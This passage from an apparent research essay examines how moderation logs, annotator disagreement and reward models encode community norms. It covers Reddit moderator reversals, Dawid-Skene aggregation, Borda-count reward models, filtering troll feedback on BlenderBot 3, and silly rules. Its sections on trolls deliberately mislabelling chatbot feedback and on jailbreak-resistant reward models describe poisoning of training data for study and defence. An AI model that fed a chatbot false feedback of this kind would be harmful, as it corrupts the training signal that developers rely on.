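Alipour and colleagues treat the last action on each comment as the correct one because it is the decision that stood. They found some support for this in 11,587 pairs of actions in which one human moderator reversed another. The moderator who made the reversal had served 51 days longer on average, and the researchers infer that experts were correcting less experienced colleagues.

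An average lead of 51 days in seniority is small in logs that cover five years, so junior moderators could still have reversed many decisions by senior ones. The researchers also had joining dates for only 60% of the human moderators.

Seniority can bring authority as well as skill. In *Venire*, Koshy, Choi and colleagues (2024) interviewed eight Reddit moderators about how their teams handle differences. One said that whoever does most of the work gets to make the decisions. Another said that the team tries to support its moderators even when it might disagree with them. A third compared moderating to factory work and said that moderators only need to agree "enough" with a colleague. In teams like these, a decision may stand because nobody has the energy to contest it.

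Decisions that nobody reversed are also uncertain. A moderator of r/ChangeMyView, a debating forum, told the researchers that moderators are very rarely aware of each other's decisions. Koshy and colleagues cite two earlier audits in which pairs of people on the same team judged the same comments and disagreed on 23% of them in one community and 13% in the other, compared with at most 8% in the public logs. The communities differ, but the logs probably miss a lot of disagreement, because a dispute appears only if a second moderator looks at the comment and acts.

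There is slight evidence that more experienced moderators follow the written rules a little more closely. Alipour and colleagues gave a language model each subreddit's written rules and compared its verdicts with individual moderators' actions in disputed cases. The odds of a match were about 13% higher for moderators one standard deviation above average experience than for those one standard deviation below. However, the founders may not want every rule followed to the letter, so a more direct test would be to have them rule on a sample of reversed decisions without knowing who made them.

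### Language models on disputed comments

The researchers tested six models on a sample of 24,000 cases, half of them disputed. Each model received the subreddit's name, description and rules, and decided whether to approve or remove a comment. Each score below is the average of the F1 for approvals and the F1 for removals, so random guessing would score about 0.5.

| Cases | Lowest model score | Highest model score |
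|---|---|---|
| Undisputed, humans only | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Disputed, with a bot involved | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Disputed, humans only | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Undisputed, with a bot involved | 0.38 | 0.51 |

The models did no better than guessing when human moderators had contradicted each other. Alipour and colleagues conclude that these cases are intrinsically hard and that more capable models may not help much.

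The table only partly supports this. The models did just as badly on undisputed cases that involved a bot, and they weren't much better than chance even on undisputed human decisions. They may have lacked context. Almost 40% of the comments entered the log because moderators were reviewing a whole thread, but the models were given only the comment. In one disputed case that ended in removal, the commenter merely calls something "a good experiment", and nothing in the text explains what was wrong with the comment.

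The researchers measured difficulty by how much a comment's text helped RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, predict the recorded outcome. A comment that is hard for RoBERTa may be easy for a stronger model, and the six tested models, including GPT-5 Mini and Llama 70B, are also well behind the best current ones. But if the outcome depended on which moderator looked last, no model could predict it reliably from the text, and a low score would indicate a problem with the labels.

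### Sending likely disagreements to a panel

Venire is a tool for finding disagreements among moderators before a decision becomes final. Koshy and colleagues trained a model on comments that each had one moderator's ruling, with a tag identifying that moderator in front of the text. By changing the tag on a new comment, they can predict how each member of the team would rule. Venire suggests a panel if the predictions are split, or if most of the team would probably reject the ruling a moderator has just entered. The comment then stays in the queue until a set number of moderators have voted, and they can't see each other's votes before casting their own.

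The researchers first simulated this process with 107,620 social media comments that five people had each rated for toxicity. They took one person's rating as the initial decision and selected the comments where it differed most from the predicted majority. A second person then judged these comments, and a third broke any ties. Sending just over 30% of comments to a panel gave results about as close to the five-person majority as sending all of them.

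The second simulation was more realistic. Crowd workers applied r/ChangeMyView's rule against rudeness to real comments, and the model had only 3,280 training comments with one label each. This time about 60% of comments had to go to a panel to get the same benefit. The model correctly predicted whether a comment would split the raters 62% of the time, about as often as people who were paid for correct guesses.

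Koshy and colleagues also tried sending the comments with the most evenly split predictions to panels. This uncovered disagreements but hardly made the decisions more consistent. If 55% of moderators would remove a joke, one randomly chosen moderator removes it 55% of the time and a panel of three removes it 57% of the time. If 80% would remove it, the panel removes it 90% of the time. Panels therefore help most when there is a clear majority and the first moderator was outside it. If most moderators share Ana's view of puns, a panel will overrule Ben more reliably, whatever the founders intended.

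Six moderators, most of them from other communities, then used Venire for about 20 minutes while pretending to be new to r/ChangeMyView. All six started panels when they were unsure. One, for example, was unsure whether calling someone a Marxist was an insult. Five considered a panel when the model's prediction contradicted their decision, and four took a matching prediction as a reason not to start one. One moderator valued the model as "a distilled version of past moderation decisions". Such a model could help a newcomer fit in, but it would also pass on the team's mistakes. The researchers didn't test Venire on a live queue.

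Panels would also give a developer several independent rulings on the same comment, which ordinary logs rarely contain.

### One true label or several standards

A developer who has several rulings on the same posts still has to combine them. The standard method comes from medicine, where Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate observers' error rates without knowing the right answers. They assumed that each case has one true label and that each observer makes mistakes at fixed rates, independently of the others. Applied to the forum, the procedure is:

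1. Guess the true label of each post, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct, and count how often each moderator misses a violation or removes an acceptable post.
3. Use these error rates to recalculate the probability that each post is a violation, giving more weight to the more accurate moderators.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each judge the same 100 posts.

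| Posts | Ana | Carla | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 spam posts | Remove | Remove | Remove |
| 40 repair questions | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| 20 puns | Remove | Remove | Keep |

By majority vote, 60 posts are violations. By that standard, Ana and Carla made no errors and Ben missed 20 of the 60. Recalculating gives the same result, because if moderators who never remove an acceptable post removed the puns, the puns must be violations. If Ben alone judges another post and keeps it, the method still gives it a one-in-three chance of being a violation.

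But Ben removed all of the spam and kept all of the puns, so he hasn't been careless. The Dawid-Skene method can't detect this pattern because it uses only the verdicts, not the content of the posts. A moderator who overlooked a third of all violations at random would produce the same counts on average. The model also fits the counts perfectly, so checking its fit wouldn't reveal the problem. If the founders like puns, Ben is the only one of the three moderators following their intention, but the method has rated him the least reliable.

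Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, compare three radiologists who examined chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers for thickening of the lining around the lungs. They estimate that the second radiologist missed 36% of the true cases and reported thickening in 3.5% of the healthy men, while the other two missed about 24% and 25% and reported thickening in about 1% of the healthy men. Walter and Irwig say that the second radiologist may have been less accurate or may have used different diagnostic criteria, and that the other two may have shared some errors. They also warn that assuming a senior clinician is always right biases the error rates estimated for everyone else. Treating a senior Reddit moderator's reversal as the truth would bias the estimates for other moderators in the same way.

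Another approach, used by Venire, is to predict each judge's verdicts individually from the text. Such a model would learn that Ana removes puns and Ben keeps them, so the founders could see that the team is unanimous about spam but split two to one on puns. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) describes a model of this kind and warns that adjusting the judges' weights to predict the majority better could sideline minority views even more than a majority vote does.

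Models of individual judges can reproduce their mistakes as well as their principles. If Ben hurries on Friday evenings and lets spam through, the model may treat this as part of his standard. As a compromise, *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) estimates one true label per item for each group of judges, along with how often each person answers carelessly. It was tested on 500 simulated items, with five labels each from a pool of 150 simulated judges, four-fifths of whom belonged to the majority group. As the two groups differed on more items, Dawid-Skene and four other methods recovered fewer of the minority's true labels, while NUTMEG recovered most of them.

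The test favoured NUTMEG, because the simulated judges in each group all had the same standard, as NUTMEG assumes. NUTMEG also needs data on who belongs to which group. The bicycle forum's developer might try grouping people by age or personality, which *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (Sang and Stanton, 2021) linked to how 170 people labelled hate speech. But Xu and Jurgens report that demographic traits don't consistently explain differences on less socially charged tasks, and the people who agree with Ben about puns may have nothing else in common.

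### What a reward model does with a divided group

Developers who train reward models often pool everyone's choices without recording who made them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a reward model trained this way ranks answers by the *Borda count*, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the alternatives.

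Training adjusts an answer's score until its predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, matches its actual average win rate. A higher score means a higher predicted average, so the scores rank the answers in the same order as their Borda counts.

Suppose 100 annotators compare three answers to a question about squeaking brakes. One is plain, one adds a good pun, and one adds a stale pun. Sixty annotators rank them in that order. The other 40 like the good pun best, then the stale pun, then the plain answer. If each pair of answers is compared equally often, the results are as follows.

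| Answer | Preferred to plain | Preferred to good pun | Preferred to stale pun | Borda count | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Good pun | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
| Stale pun | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

The good pun gets the highest score, even though 60 of the 100 annotators prefer the plain answer to both of the others. The reward model's scores predict that 58% of people would choose the good pun over the plain answer, but only 40% do. Without the stale pun, the plain answer would win, so the ranking depends partly on which other answers the developer happened to collect. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, consider this a particular problem for chatbots, which often produce many near-copies of the same answer.

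Annotators can also gain by lying. If the 60 who prefer the plain answer pretended to like the stale pun more than the good one, the good pun's Borda count would fall to 40% and the plain answer would win. The labels would then no longer show what those annotators think of puns.

Pooled comparisons also leave out how much each choice matters to people. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users come mostly from high-income families. Most of them would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. The few users who need the grants lose far more than the others gain. The researchers prove that no method using only such comparisons can always rank the options correctly by average benefit.

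The theorem assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Halpern and colleagues describe what can happen when these conditions change. Real reward models score every answer with the same parameters, so a model can rank an answer below one that every annotator likes less. Many developers also replace the annotators' split on each pair with the majority's choice before training. This produces the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head majorities they win, and the plain answer would then come first. According to *Differential Voting* (2026), changing the formula for the training penalty can also change the voting rule. A developer making what looks like a technical choice may therefore be deciding whose standard prevails.

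Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest having the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. They tried this on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which annotators judged one part for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. In one version of the model, the answers themselves accounted for 89% of the variation in scores in the helpfulness data and 77% in the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were combined. This drop revealed the mixture even though the model had no information about which instructions the annotators had followed.

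The researchers then scored each answer near the bottom of its predicted range. They tested this on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer for 25% of these prompts, and the most cautious version did so for 13%. Accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. This caution makes sense for dangerous requests, but on the forum it would count against any joke that divided the members, even if the founders liked it.

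Recording which annotator made each choice would help more. If each annotator makes only one comparison, a group in which everyone is indifferent can look the same as one split evenly between two firm, opposing preferences, because annotators choose each answer half the time in both. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain conditions, two comparisons from each annotator are enough to work out what share of the group holds each set of preferences. A developer who has deleted the annotators' identities can't link those comparisons, however many are in the data.

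## Playful feedback and arbitrary rules

Ana and Ben disagree about puns, but both are serious about their decisions. A log can also contain sanctions that the enforcer never meant as a penalty. A developer can easily confuse these with serious sanctions under a rule that has no obvious purpose, because in both cases the developer sees a penalty and can't find any harm that explains it.

In July 2018, the Reddit community r/thanosdidnothingwrong banned half of its own members. It is named after Thanos, the villain of the film *Avengers: Infinity War*, who kills half of the universe by snapping his fingers. According to the BBC's *Avengers' Thanos sparks biggest ban in Reddit history*, a thread on whether to go ahead received more than 150,000 upvotes, Reddit's administrators approved the plan, and its engineers wrote a program to choose at random whom to ban. The Independent's *Reddit sees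 biggest ever ban of hundreds of thousands of users* reported that the ban had removed more than 350,000 people, many of whom had joined hoping to be banned. If that was half of the membership, the community had grown to over 700,000 members, from about 282,000 when the BBC described the plan.

We can compare this with a town whose dress code requires people to cover their heads in public. Going bareheaded harms nobody, but the neighbours are serious when they scold anyone who does it.

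The neighbours' sanction depends on what people do, because they scold only those without a head covering, whereas Reddit's program ignored what members had posted. People also respond to the threat differently, since residents put on hats to avoid a scolding but Reddit users rushed to join the forum.

Neither clue is reliable alone. A joke sanction can depend on conduct, as when a moderator on the bicycle forum bans a regular member for an hour because of a terrible pun, and protesters sometimes seek out serious penalties. It also helps to check how long the sanction lasts and whether the moderator lifts it as soon as the target objects.

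Joke sanctions can far outnumber ordinary ones in a data set. If a developer combined the 350,000 Thanos bans with 10,000 ordinary bans from other forums, 97% of the bans would be part of the joke. A model trained on these records might learn to treat discussing Thanos as one of the worst offenses on Reddit.

### Judging single labels and whole records

Playful feedback more often comes as single clicks. If a chatbot has buttons for rating its answers, some people will press the wrong one for fun or to teach it bad habits. Researchers at Meta prepared for this when they released BlenderBot 3, a chatbot they planned to improve using conversations with the public. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, tested ways to filter out such feedback. They call honest users *helpers* and the others *trolls*.

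They used real messages that crowdworkers had written and labelled as safe or unsafe, but simulated the users. Each user supplied about ten labelled messages. Half of the users were helpers, who labelled everything correctly, and the rest were trolls, who gave the wrong label 80% of the time in the main condition. The researchers trained a small classifier on 200 of these messages and tested it on 1,000 correctly labelled ones. They gave safe and unsafe messages equal weight, so guessing would give a 50% error rate.

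Each filter below first trains a classifier on part of the data and uses it to predict the labels of the rest. *Per-example removal* discards every label that contradicts the prediction. *Per-user removal* discards all labels from users with too many contradictions. The combined method discards the users with the most contradictions, then applies per-example removal to the remaining labels.

| Filter | Helpers only | Trolls flip 80% of labels | Trolls label at random 80% of the time | Trolls call everything safe | Trolls submit only disguised abuse and call it safe |
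|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 16% | 21% | 21% |
| Per-example removal | 5% | 19% | 8% | 20% | 31% |
| Per-user removal | 6% | 23% | 13% | 20% | 38% |
| Combined | 5% | 12% | 8% | 10% | 28% |
| Perfect removal of troll data | 4% | 8% | 6% | 6% | 5% |

A user's whole record is useful because a single contradiction may be the classifier's mistake. Suppose the classifier is right 80% of the time. It will contradict 20% of a helper's labels and 68% of the labels from a troll who flips 80% of them. If half of the users are trolls, a user is 77% likely to be a troll after one contradiction and 99.7% likely after seven contradictions in ten labels.

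Yet per-user removal did worse than per-example removal in the main condition, with an error of 23% versus 19%. Ju and colleagues explain that per-user removal is too severe because it also discards the correct labels that part-time trolls provide. Wrongly removing a helper loses about ten good labels at once. The combined method can remove whole users less readily because it also checks individual labels. It still wasted a lot of data, since only 54% of the examples it removed in the main condition were troll examples.

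No filter improved on ordinary training when trolls submitted only abuse without obvious swear words and labelled it safe. The data contained no correctly labelled examples of such messages, so there was little in it to teach the classifier that the trolls' labels were wrong. Ju and colleagues report that everything per-user removal discarded in this condition really was troll data, so it is puzzling that the error rate rose from 21% to 38%.

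### How honest real users were

Ju and colleagues also tried a per-user method on 527 messages sent to BlenderBot 3. Considering a person's other messages made it easier to pick out the bad ones. But this test was for rude or nonsensical messages, not false ratings, and people who insult a chatbot may still rate it honestly.

Later data suggest that many of them do. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, used a safety classifier to sort about 227,000 BlenderBot 3 conversations. They called a conversation adversarial if the classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages, and about a quarter of the conversations met that threshold. Crowdworkers then judged a sample of the chatbot's messages.

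| What the user did with the chatbot's message | Crowdworkers called it good, standard conversations | Crowdworkers called it good, adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Liked it | 91.7% | 80.9% |
| Gave no feedback | 84.8% | 76.6% |
| Marked it inappropriate | 44.0% | 50.0% |
| Marked it off topic | 38.8% | 35.6% |

Adversarial users' complaints were about as informative as everyone else's, although their likes were somewhat less so. If these users had pressed buttons at random, every percentage in the last column would be close to 77%. If most had deliberately pressed the wrong button, crowdworkers would have preferred the messages that these users marked as bad.

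Crowdworkers still approved of nearly half of the messages that users had marked inappropriate. The two groups may have had different standards, so this doesn't mean that half of the complaints were false. Measured agreement also depends on how the workers' votes are combined. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) found in *BlenderBot 3* that crowdworkers agreed with 70% of users' likes and 79% of their dislikes, but a message counted as disliked if any one of three workers disliked it. If each worker independently objected to 10% of good messages, this rule would make crowdworkers disagree with 27% of honest likes.

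When Xu and colleagues applied per-user removal to users' ratings before training a reward model, the model's accuracy rose only from 80.7% to 82.0%. The gain may have been small because most real feedback was honest, which would leave a filter for trolls little to correct. A reward model trained on crowdworkers' labels reached 88.8% with about a quarter as much data, but it had an advantage because the test also used crowdworkers' labels.

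Filters based on a user's overall record can miss playful feedback aimed at one person. Suppose a member of the bicycle forum flags nine of his friend's ten posts as off-topic, though all nine give good brake advice, and judges 190 other posts honestly. Only 4.5% of his 200 judgments are false, so such a filter would probably keep his feedback. The developer could find the pattern by checking whose posts he flags. If the friend flags his posts in return and the two keep helping each other with repairs, they are probably playing.

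### Why consistent lies are easier to decode

Ilagan (2023), in *Learning to love diligent trolls*, argues that developers shouldn't always discard a troll's labels. A *diligent* troll works out the right answer and gives the opposite one, while a *lazy* troll answers at random. Here are five labels from a helper and a diligent troll on the bicycle forum:

| | Spam | Brake advice | Insult | Tyre question | Scam |
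|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helper | Remove | Keep | Remove | Keep | Remove |
| Diligent troll | Keep | Remove | Keep | Remove | Keep |

Anyone who knows that the second row is inverted can recover the first by swapping every label. A lazy troll's row can't be decoded this way because its labels have no connection with the posts.

A diligent troll's labels provide far more information than a lazy troll's. When half of the posts are violations, a label that is always correct carries one bit of information. A diligent troll who inverts 95% of labels provides about 0.71 bits per label, the same as a helper who is right 95% of the time. A lazy troll who chooses 95% of labels by tossing a coin and gives the rest correctly is right 52.5% of the time and provides about 0.002 bits per label.

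Ilagan simulated 50 users and 200 messages, with five users labelling each message. Either 50% or 90% of the users were trolls, and each troll corrupted 80% or 95% of their labels. Helpers made mistakes 5% of the time.

Majority voting fails when 90% of the users are diligent trolls who invert 95% of their labels. A randomly chosen user is right 14% of the time, so a vote among five users gives the correct answer for only about 2% of messages. If the trolls are lazy instead, the vote is right about 63% of the time.

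Ilagan's alternative is *latent class analysis*, a close relative of Dawid and Skene's method. If a user consistently contradicts the helpers, the method learns to treat that user's "safe" labels as evidence for "unsafe". It recovered the correct labels very accurately when 90% of the users were diligent trolls who inverted 95% of their labels. When 90% were lazy and answered mostly at random, it was very inaccurate and sometimes did worse than a majority vote.

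Like the calculation with three moderators, the method sorts messages into two groups without showing which group is safe, because the labels would fit just as well if every helper were a troll and every troll a helper. Ilagan resolves this by assuming that most messages are safe, which was true of his data. But most posts might be violations in a queue that members have already reported, and the same assumption would then reverse every label.

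Ilagan tested the method only on simulated users and didn't compare it directly with Ju and colleagues' filters. The method also requires several people to label each message. In his experiments the average user labelled 20 messages, five times as many as they would have if each message had gone to one person.

### Inverted labels and sincere opposite views

Ben's decisions about puns are also the opposite of Ana's, but he isn't trolling. If the log contained only puns, the developer could not distinguish him from someone who inverts labels for fun.

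The developer needs some posts that people who understand the forum wouldn't sincerely disagree about, such as an advertisement for diet pills in a thread about brakes. Ben removes the advertisement, while somebody who inverts everything keeps it. A subtler troll might invert only the labels on puns. The developer could then look at what the person does elsewhere. Somebody who sincerely thinks puns belong on the forum will probably post a few and complain when Ana removes them. Asking for reasons also helps, though a determined troll can make some up.

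The reason two rows are opposite may not matter for predicting the founders' decisions. If the founders have ruled on enough puns to show that Ana is right, the developer can invert Ben's labels on puns and use them too. But if the developer wants to know what the members think, inverting the labels would record Ben as wanting the opposite of what he wants.

### Rules with no direct benefit

The neighbours who enforce the dress code are sincere and consistent, so their labels are neither jokes nor inversions, but the rule has no obvious reason behind it. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, call this a *silly rule*, meaning that nobody else gains any direct material benefit when a person follows it. Following an *important rule*, such as a speed limit, does directly benefit others. They stress that a silly rule can mean a great deal to the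 people who live by it.

One example is the Awá, a people in Brazil whose men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. In one season, ethnographers counted 402 arrows on nine foraging trips, and the men used only nine of the arrows. The men smoke the feathers, keep the arrows warm and use only dark feathers, although none of this seems to make an arrow fly better. One man makes much longer arrows with bright feathers. The others mock him, and he doesn't socialise with the rest of the village.

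A machine that watched the Awá to learn how to make useful arrows might skip the warming and use any feathers. Its arrows would work, but the machine would be breaking the group's norms. The mockery is the best evidence that these practices are norms and not just habits.

### How a harmless rule reveals enforcement

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a mathematical model to explain why groups might benefit from silly rules. In each interaction, one member is a potential victim and another is a bystander. Some members are *punishers*, who always act against violations, and the rest never do. Punishers accept a small loss to signal that they are punishers. An outsider then obeys the rule if the bystander is a punisher and breaks it otherwise.

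When the rule is important, the victim gains 1 point if the bystander is a punisher and loses 1 point if not. When the rule is silly, the victim neither gains nor loses points. Members don't know what share of the group are punishers, but they revise their estimates after each interaction. They can leave at any time for a payoff of zero, so staying is worthwhile only if more than half of the members are punishers and signalling takes away few enough points.

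Silly rules let members learn about each other without risking a loss. Suppose a member initially estimates that 60% of the group punish violations, but is unsure enough that this estimate carries only the weight of two observations. If her first interaction is with someone who doesn't punish, her estimate falls to 40%, and she may leave a group that was worth staying in. Now suppose there are nine silly interactions for every important one. After ten interactions, six of them with punishers, her estimate is still 60%, and she could have lost a point in at most one of the ten.

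The simulations used groups of 100 members and varied the proportion of silly interactions, the cost of signalling, the share of punishers and how confident members were at the start. Adding silly interactions didn't reduce the number of important ones.

| Members' initial estimate of the share of punishers | True share | Effect of more silly rules |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, held confidently | 60% | More groups shrink or collapse, because signalling costs add up |
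| 60%, held with little confidence | 60% | More groups survive, if signalling is cheap |
| 60%, held with little confidence | 40% | Groups collapse sooner, if signalling is cheap |

In the second case, about 75% of the groups in which nine in ten interactions involved silly rules survived for 250 time steps, with an average of 50 members. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members before they stabilised. In the third case, a quick collapse is better, because members of a group with so few punishers lose points on average by staying.

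A member can easily lose more than she gains. With 60% punishers, she gains an average of 0.1 points per important interaction, since she is the victim only half of the time. If there are ten interactions for every important one and a punisher loses 0.02 points in each, she loses 0.2 points to gain 0.1. At 0.0005 points per interaction, one of the levels that the researchers tested, she would lose only 0.005.

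On the bicycle forum, a silly rule might require every thread title to begin with a bicycle's brand. Members often forget, and moderators who are online correct the title within minutes. A newcomer can then tell that moderators are active without waiting for a scam or an insult. This could also help with the problem of the park wardens, where an observer can't interpret a lack of enforcement without knowing how active the enforcers are.

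The inference works in the model because a punisher enforces every rule, but real enforcers may not. If software corrects the titles, quick corrections are not evidence that a moderator would act on harassment. A moderator might also enjoy correcting titles because it is easier than dealing with an angry member.

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, studied a different benefit, practice. Their simulated agents collected berries, including a poisonous type whose effect appeared only after 100 time steps. In some runs, eating the poisonous berry was taboo, and the software marked agents that ate it so that others could punish them. In other runs, a harmless berry was taboo as well. An agent gained a net 15 points for punishing a marked agent, which lost 35, but lost 20 points for punishing an unmarked one.

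The extra taboo helped agents learn to punish and comply faster and more stably, and achieve better outcomes in the middle stages of learning. More kinds of violation gave them more opportunities to learn how punishment works. However, the researchers wrote the rules and built in the reward for enforcing them, so the experiment doesn't explain how a group would come to adopt a silly rule by itself.

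### A pointless rule can still be an intended one

The intended norm is what the founders want people to do, whether or not they have a good reason. A developer therefore can't conclude that the founders don't mean a rule just because it serves no purpose. People may follow a dress code to express who they are, or because they value doing things the same way as their neighbours.

Outsiders are also bad at recognising purposes. Köster and colleagues mention that some Latin American groups by custom add ash to the pot when cooking maize. People who do this can generally explain it only as a tradition, but the ash helps the body absorb niacin and so prevents pellagra, a potentially fatal disease.

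The fact that a rule looks pointless is therefore weak evidence about whether its founders mean it. Suppose 30% of the rules that founders mean seriously look pointless to a developer, as do 60% of the rules they have abandoned or wrote as jokes. A developer who was 80% sure that the founders mean the title rule should become about 67% sure after finding it pointless. If the developer then sees moderators correcting titles every day and the founders taking care over their own, the developer should become more confident again.

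Knowing that a rule is silly is more useful for deciding how far to apply it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe two mistakes an AI system could make if it ignored the difference. It might expect dress codes to be as similar from place to place as speeding rules. Unlike important rules, which usually vary for a reason, silly ones can vary arbitrarily. It might also treat every enforced rule as equally important, and compromise on all of them equally when it can't comply with everything. A model that has learned to moderate the bicycle forum should expect a kayaking forum to ban scams too, but not to require brand names in titles. If a hundred scams arrive in one night, it should remove them before dealing with titles.

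Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ask, but do not answer, what would happen if many AI systems joined a human group and ignored its silly rules. Members might have less information about how well the group enforces its rules if they judge this partly by watching the silly ones.

### Learning hidden rules from exclusion

Common sense can't help anyone guess an arbitrary rule, so researchers use such rules to test whether a model can learn a norm from sanctions. In the experiments that Wynn and colleagues published in October 2026, the newcomer was a small model, Gemma-3 4B, which debated 50 difficult multiple-choice questions with two GPT-5 Nano agents. The two agents followed one of 48 norms, such as including a tick symbol, starting with the invented word "gramblix" or writing fewer than 30 words. The norm was hidden from the newcomer, which got "No response." for breaking it. The newcomer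 mostly watched at first and took part more often as the questions went on.

Even when it remembered the last ten debates, the newcomer answered less than 30% of the questions correctly, well below its score when the others shared their reasoning unconditionally. A much stronger model from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet series also largely failed to follow the norms with the same approach.

The instructions may explain part of this failure. The newcomer was told to find constructive ways to restart the conversation if others wouldn't engage, but not that the group might have a hidden rule. A newcomer that reads "No response." might reasonably try being friendlier or explaining its answer better.

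Wynn and colleagues added a second model that studied the transcripts and edited the newcomer's messages before the newcomer sent them. In several versions, the instructions explicitly told this second model to look for a norm. The edited messages followed the norm 69% of the time on average with Gemma 4 31B as the editor, 36% with Qwen3 8B and 35% with GPT-5 Nano. The last two are small models, so their scores are weak evidence about the best current models.

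Some norms were also harder to carry out than to discover. Norms that required inserting a symbol or fixed phrase had an average success rate of 61%, compared with 17% for those that required an exact count. Success could also depend heavily on the specific word required. With one method, Qwen3 8B started messages with the required word 62% of the time when it was "gramblix", but only 1.6% of the time when it was "zorbax".

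Editors that followed the norm more often also tended to copy more of the other agents' irrelevant habits. Each habit belonged to only one agent, so the newcomer could have noticed that agents without it still received full answers.

In a further test, Wynn and colleagues gave copying a drawback by limiting the newcomer's messages to 200 words and assigning the other agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet. Both the newcomer and its editor knew about the limit. With Gemma 4 31B as the editor, accuracy and norm-following both fell by more than half, which suggests that the model kept copying even when this left little room for the answer. Earlier research found that preschool children copy fewer unnecessary actions when copying has a drawback.

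A newer experiment shows that larger models have the problem too. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four smaller models in simulated places such as a café or a clothes shop. The newcomer has to complete simple tasks, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving, in a community with one of 50 arbitrary norms. The norm might forbid a particular exit or require people to queue in a zigzag. Whenever someone breaks it, a red X appears on that person for everyone to see.

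The newcomer spends 200 steps in the community and writes down what it thinks the norm is. The researchers then test the newcomer in new situations where the shortest route always breaks the norm. The best model finished its tasks without breaking the norm in 55.3% of the tests.

The models sometimes changed their behaviour after being sanctioned themselves, but they learned little from watching others be sanctioned. Extra training barely improved this. A moderation log consists almost entirely of other people's sanctions, so a model that only reads the bicycle forum's log may misunderstand its rules. The founders could also let the model make decisions in a test thread, where moderators correct its mistakes directly and agree not to joke.

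## Which norm a model should learn

When moderators correct a model in a test thread, it can learn when they are likely to step in, or it can learn the standard they have in mind when they do. Both lead to the same behavior only if moderators see every post and always judge correctly. If the moderators sleep from one to seven in the morning, a model that has learned only when they step in will post football jokes during those hours, even though they would correct it if they were awake.

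### The bad man and the puzzled man

In an 1897 lecture, *The Path of the Law*, the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes advised students to look at law as a "bad man" would. The bad man cares whether a court will penalize him for an act, not whether the act is wrong. Holmes concluded that by "law" he meant only predictions of what courts will actually do.

H.L.A. Hart replied in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that this leaves out most of what people do with rules. A driver who stops at a red light usually treats it as a reason to stop and as grounds for criticising drivers who don't, rather than predicting a fine. Hart called this attitude the *internal point of view*. A judge needs it too, because a judge asking what the law requires isn't trying to predict her own ruling. Hart also wondered why theorists should care more about the bad man than about the "puzzled man", who is willing to do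 what is required if someone tells him what it is.

Holmes was training lawyers, whose clients pay for predictions. A forum member who asks whether a post is likely to stay up also wants a prediction, and a classifier trained on the removal log can supply it. But founders who want a chatbot for repair questions presumably want something closer to the puzzled man. People who take the internal point of view can also criticise enforcement. A member's protest that a moderator was wrong to delete her post would make no sense if the rule were simply whatever moderators delete.

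### Five candidates and four cases

A developer could train a model to follow the pattern of sanctions, the written rule, the verdict of the majority or the final decision-maker, the rule's purpose, or the standard enforcers would endorse after comparing their own decisions. Four cases from earlier sections help tell these apart. A moderator spares a newcomer's off-topic joke. An officer stops a driver going 18 mph over the limit and records the speed as 9 over. Observers in the Sharing Game more readily void a game containing a forbidden fractional offer when the player is selfish than when the player is generous. Neighbours scold anyone who goes bareheaded in a town whose dress code directly benefits nobody.

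| Target | Newcomer's joke | Driving 18 over | Sharing Game | Going bareheaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern of sanctions | Allowed for newcomers | Often a 9-over offence, more often for white drivers | Fractions matter mainly when the player is selfish | Forbidden |
| Written rule | Forbidden | An 18-over offence | Fractions forbidden to all, selfishness allowed | Forbidden |
| Majority or final judgment | Allowed | The majority of tickets carry the full fine, but this driver's ticket is final at 9 | Depends on how many Observers void each game | Forbidden |
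| Purpose | Forbidden if it gets in the way of a repair | An 18-over offence, except perhaps in an emergency | Selfishness allowed, fractions unclear | Unclear |
| Endorsed after comparison | Forbidden but excusable | Probably an 18-over offence, with no discount for race | Needs the Observers' answer | Forbidden |

Relying on the written rule works well in these four cases partly because of how they were chosen. In each, enforcement is more likely than the wording to be the source of trouble, and the wording is at least a plausible guide to what the rule's makers wanted. The same approach would have worked badly for the notice that the bicycle forum would be offline on Sunday and for Illinois's ban on fornication.

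### The pattern of sanctions

The case for learning the sanctions themselves can be put in three steps:

1. A group has a norm only if its members react to conduct that breaks it.
2. Those reactions are what an outsider can observe.
3. So a model that predicts the reactions has learned the norm.

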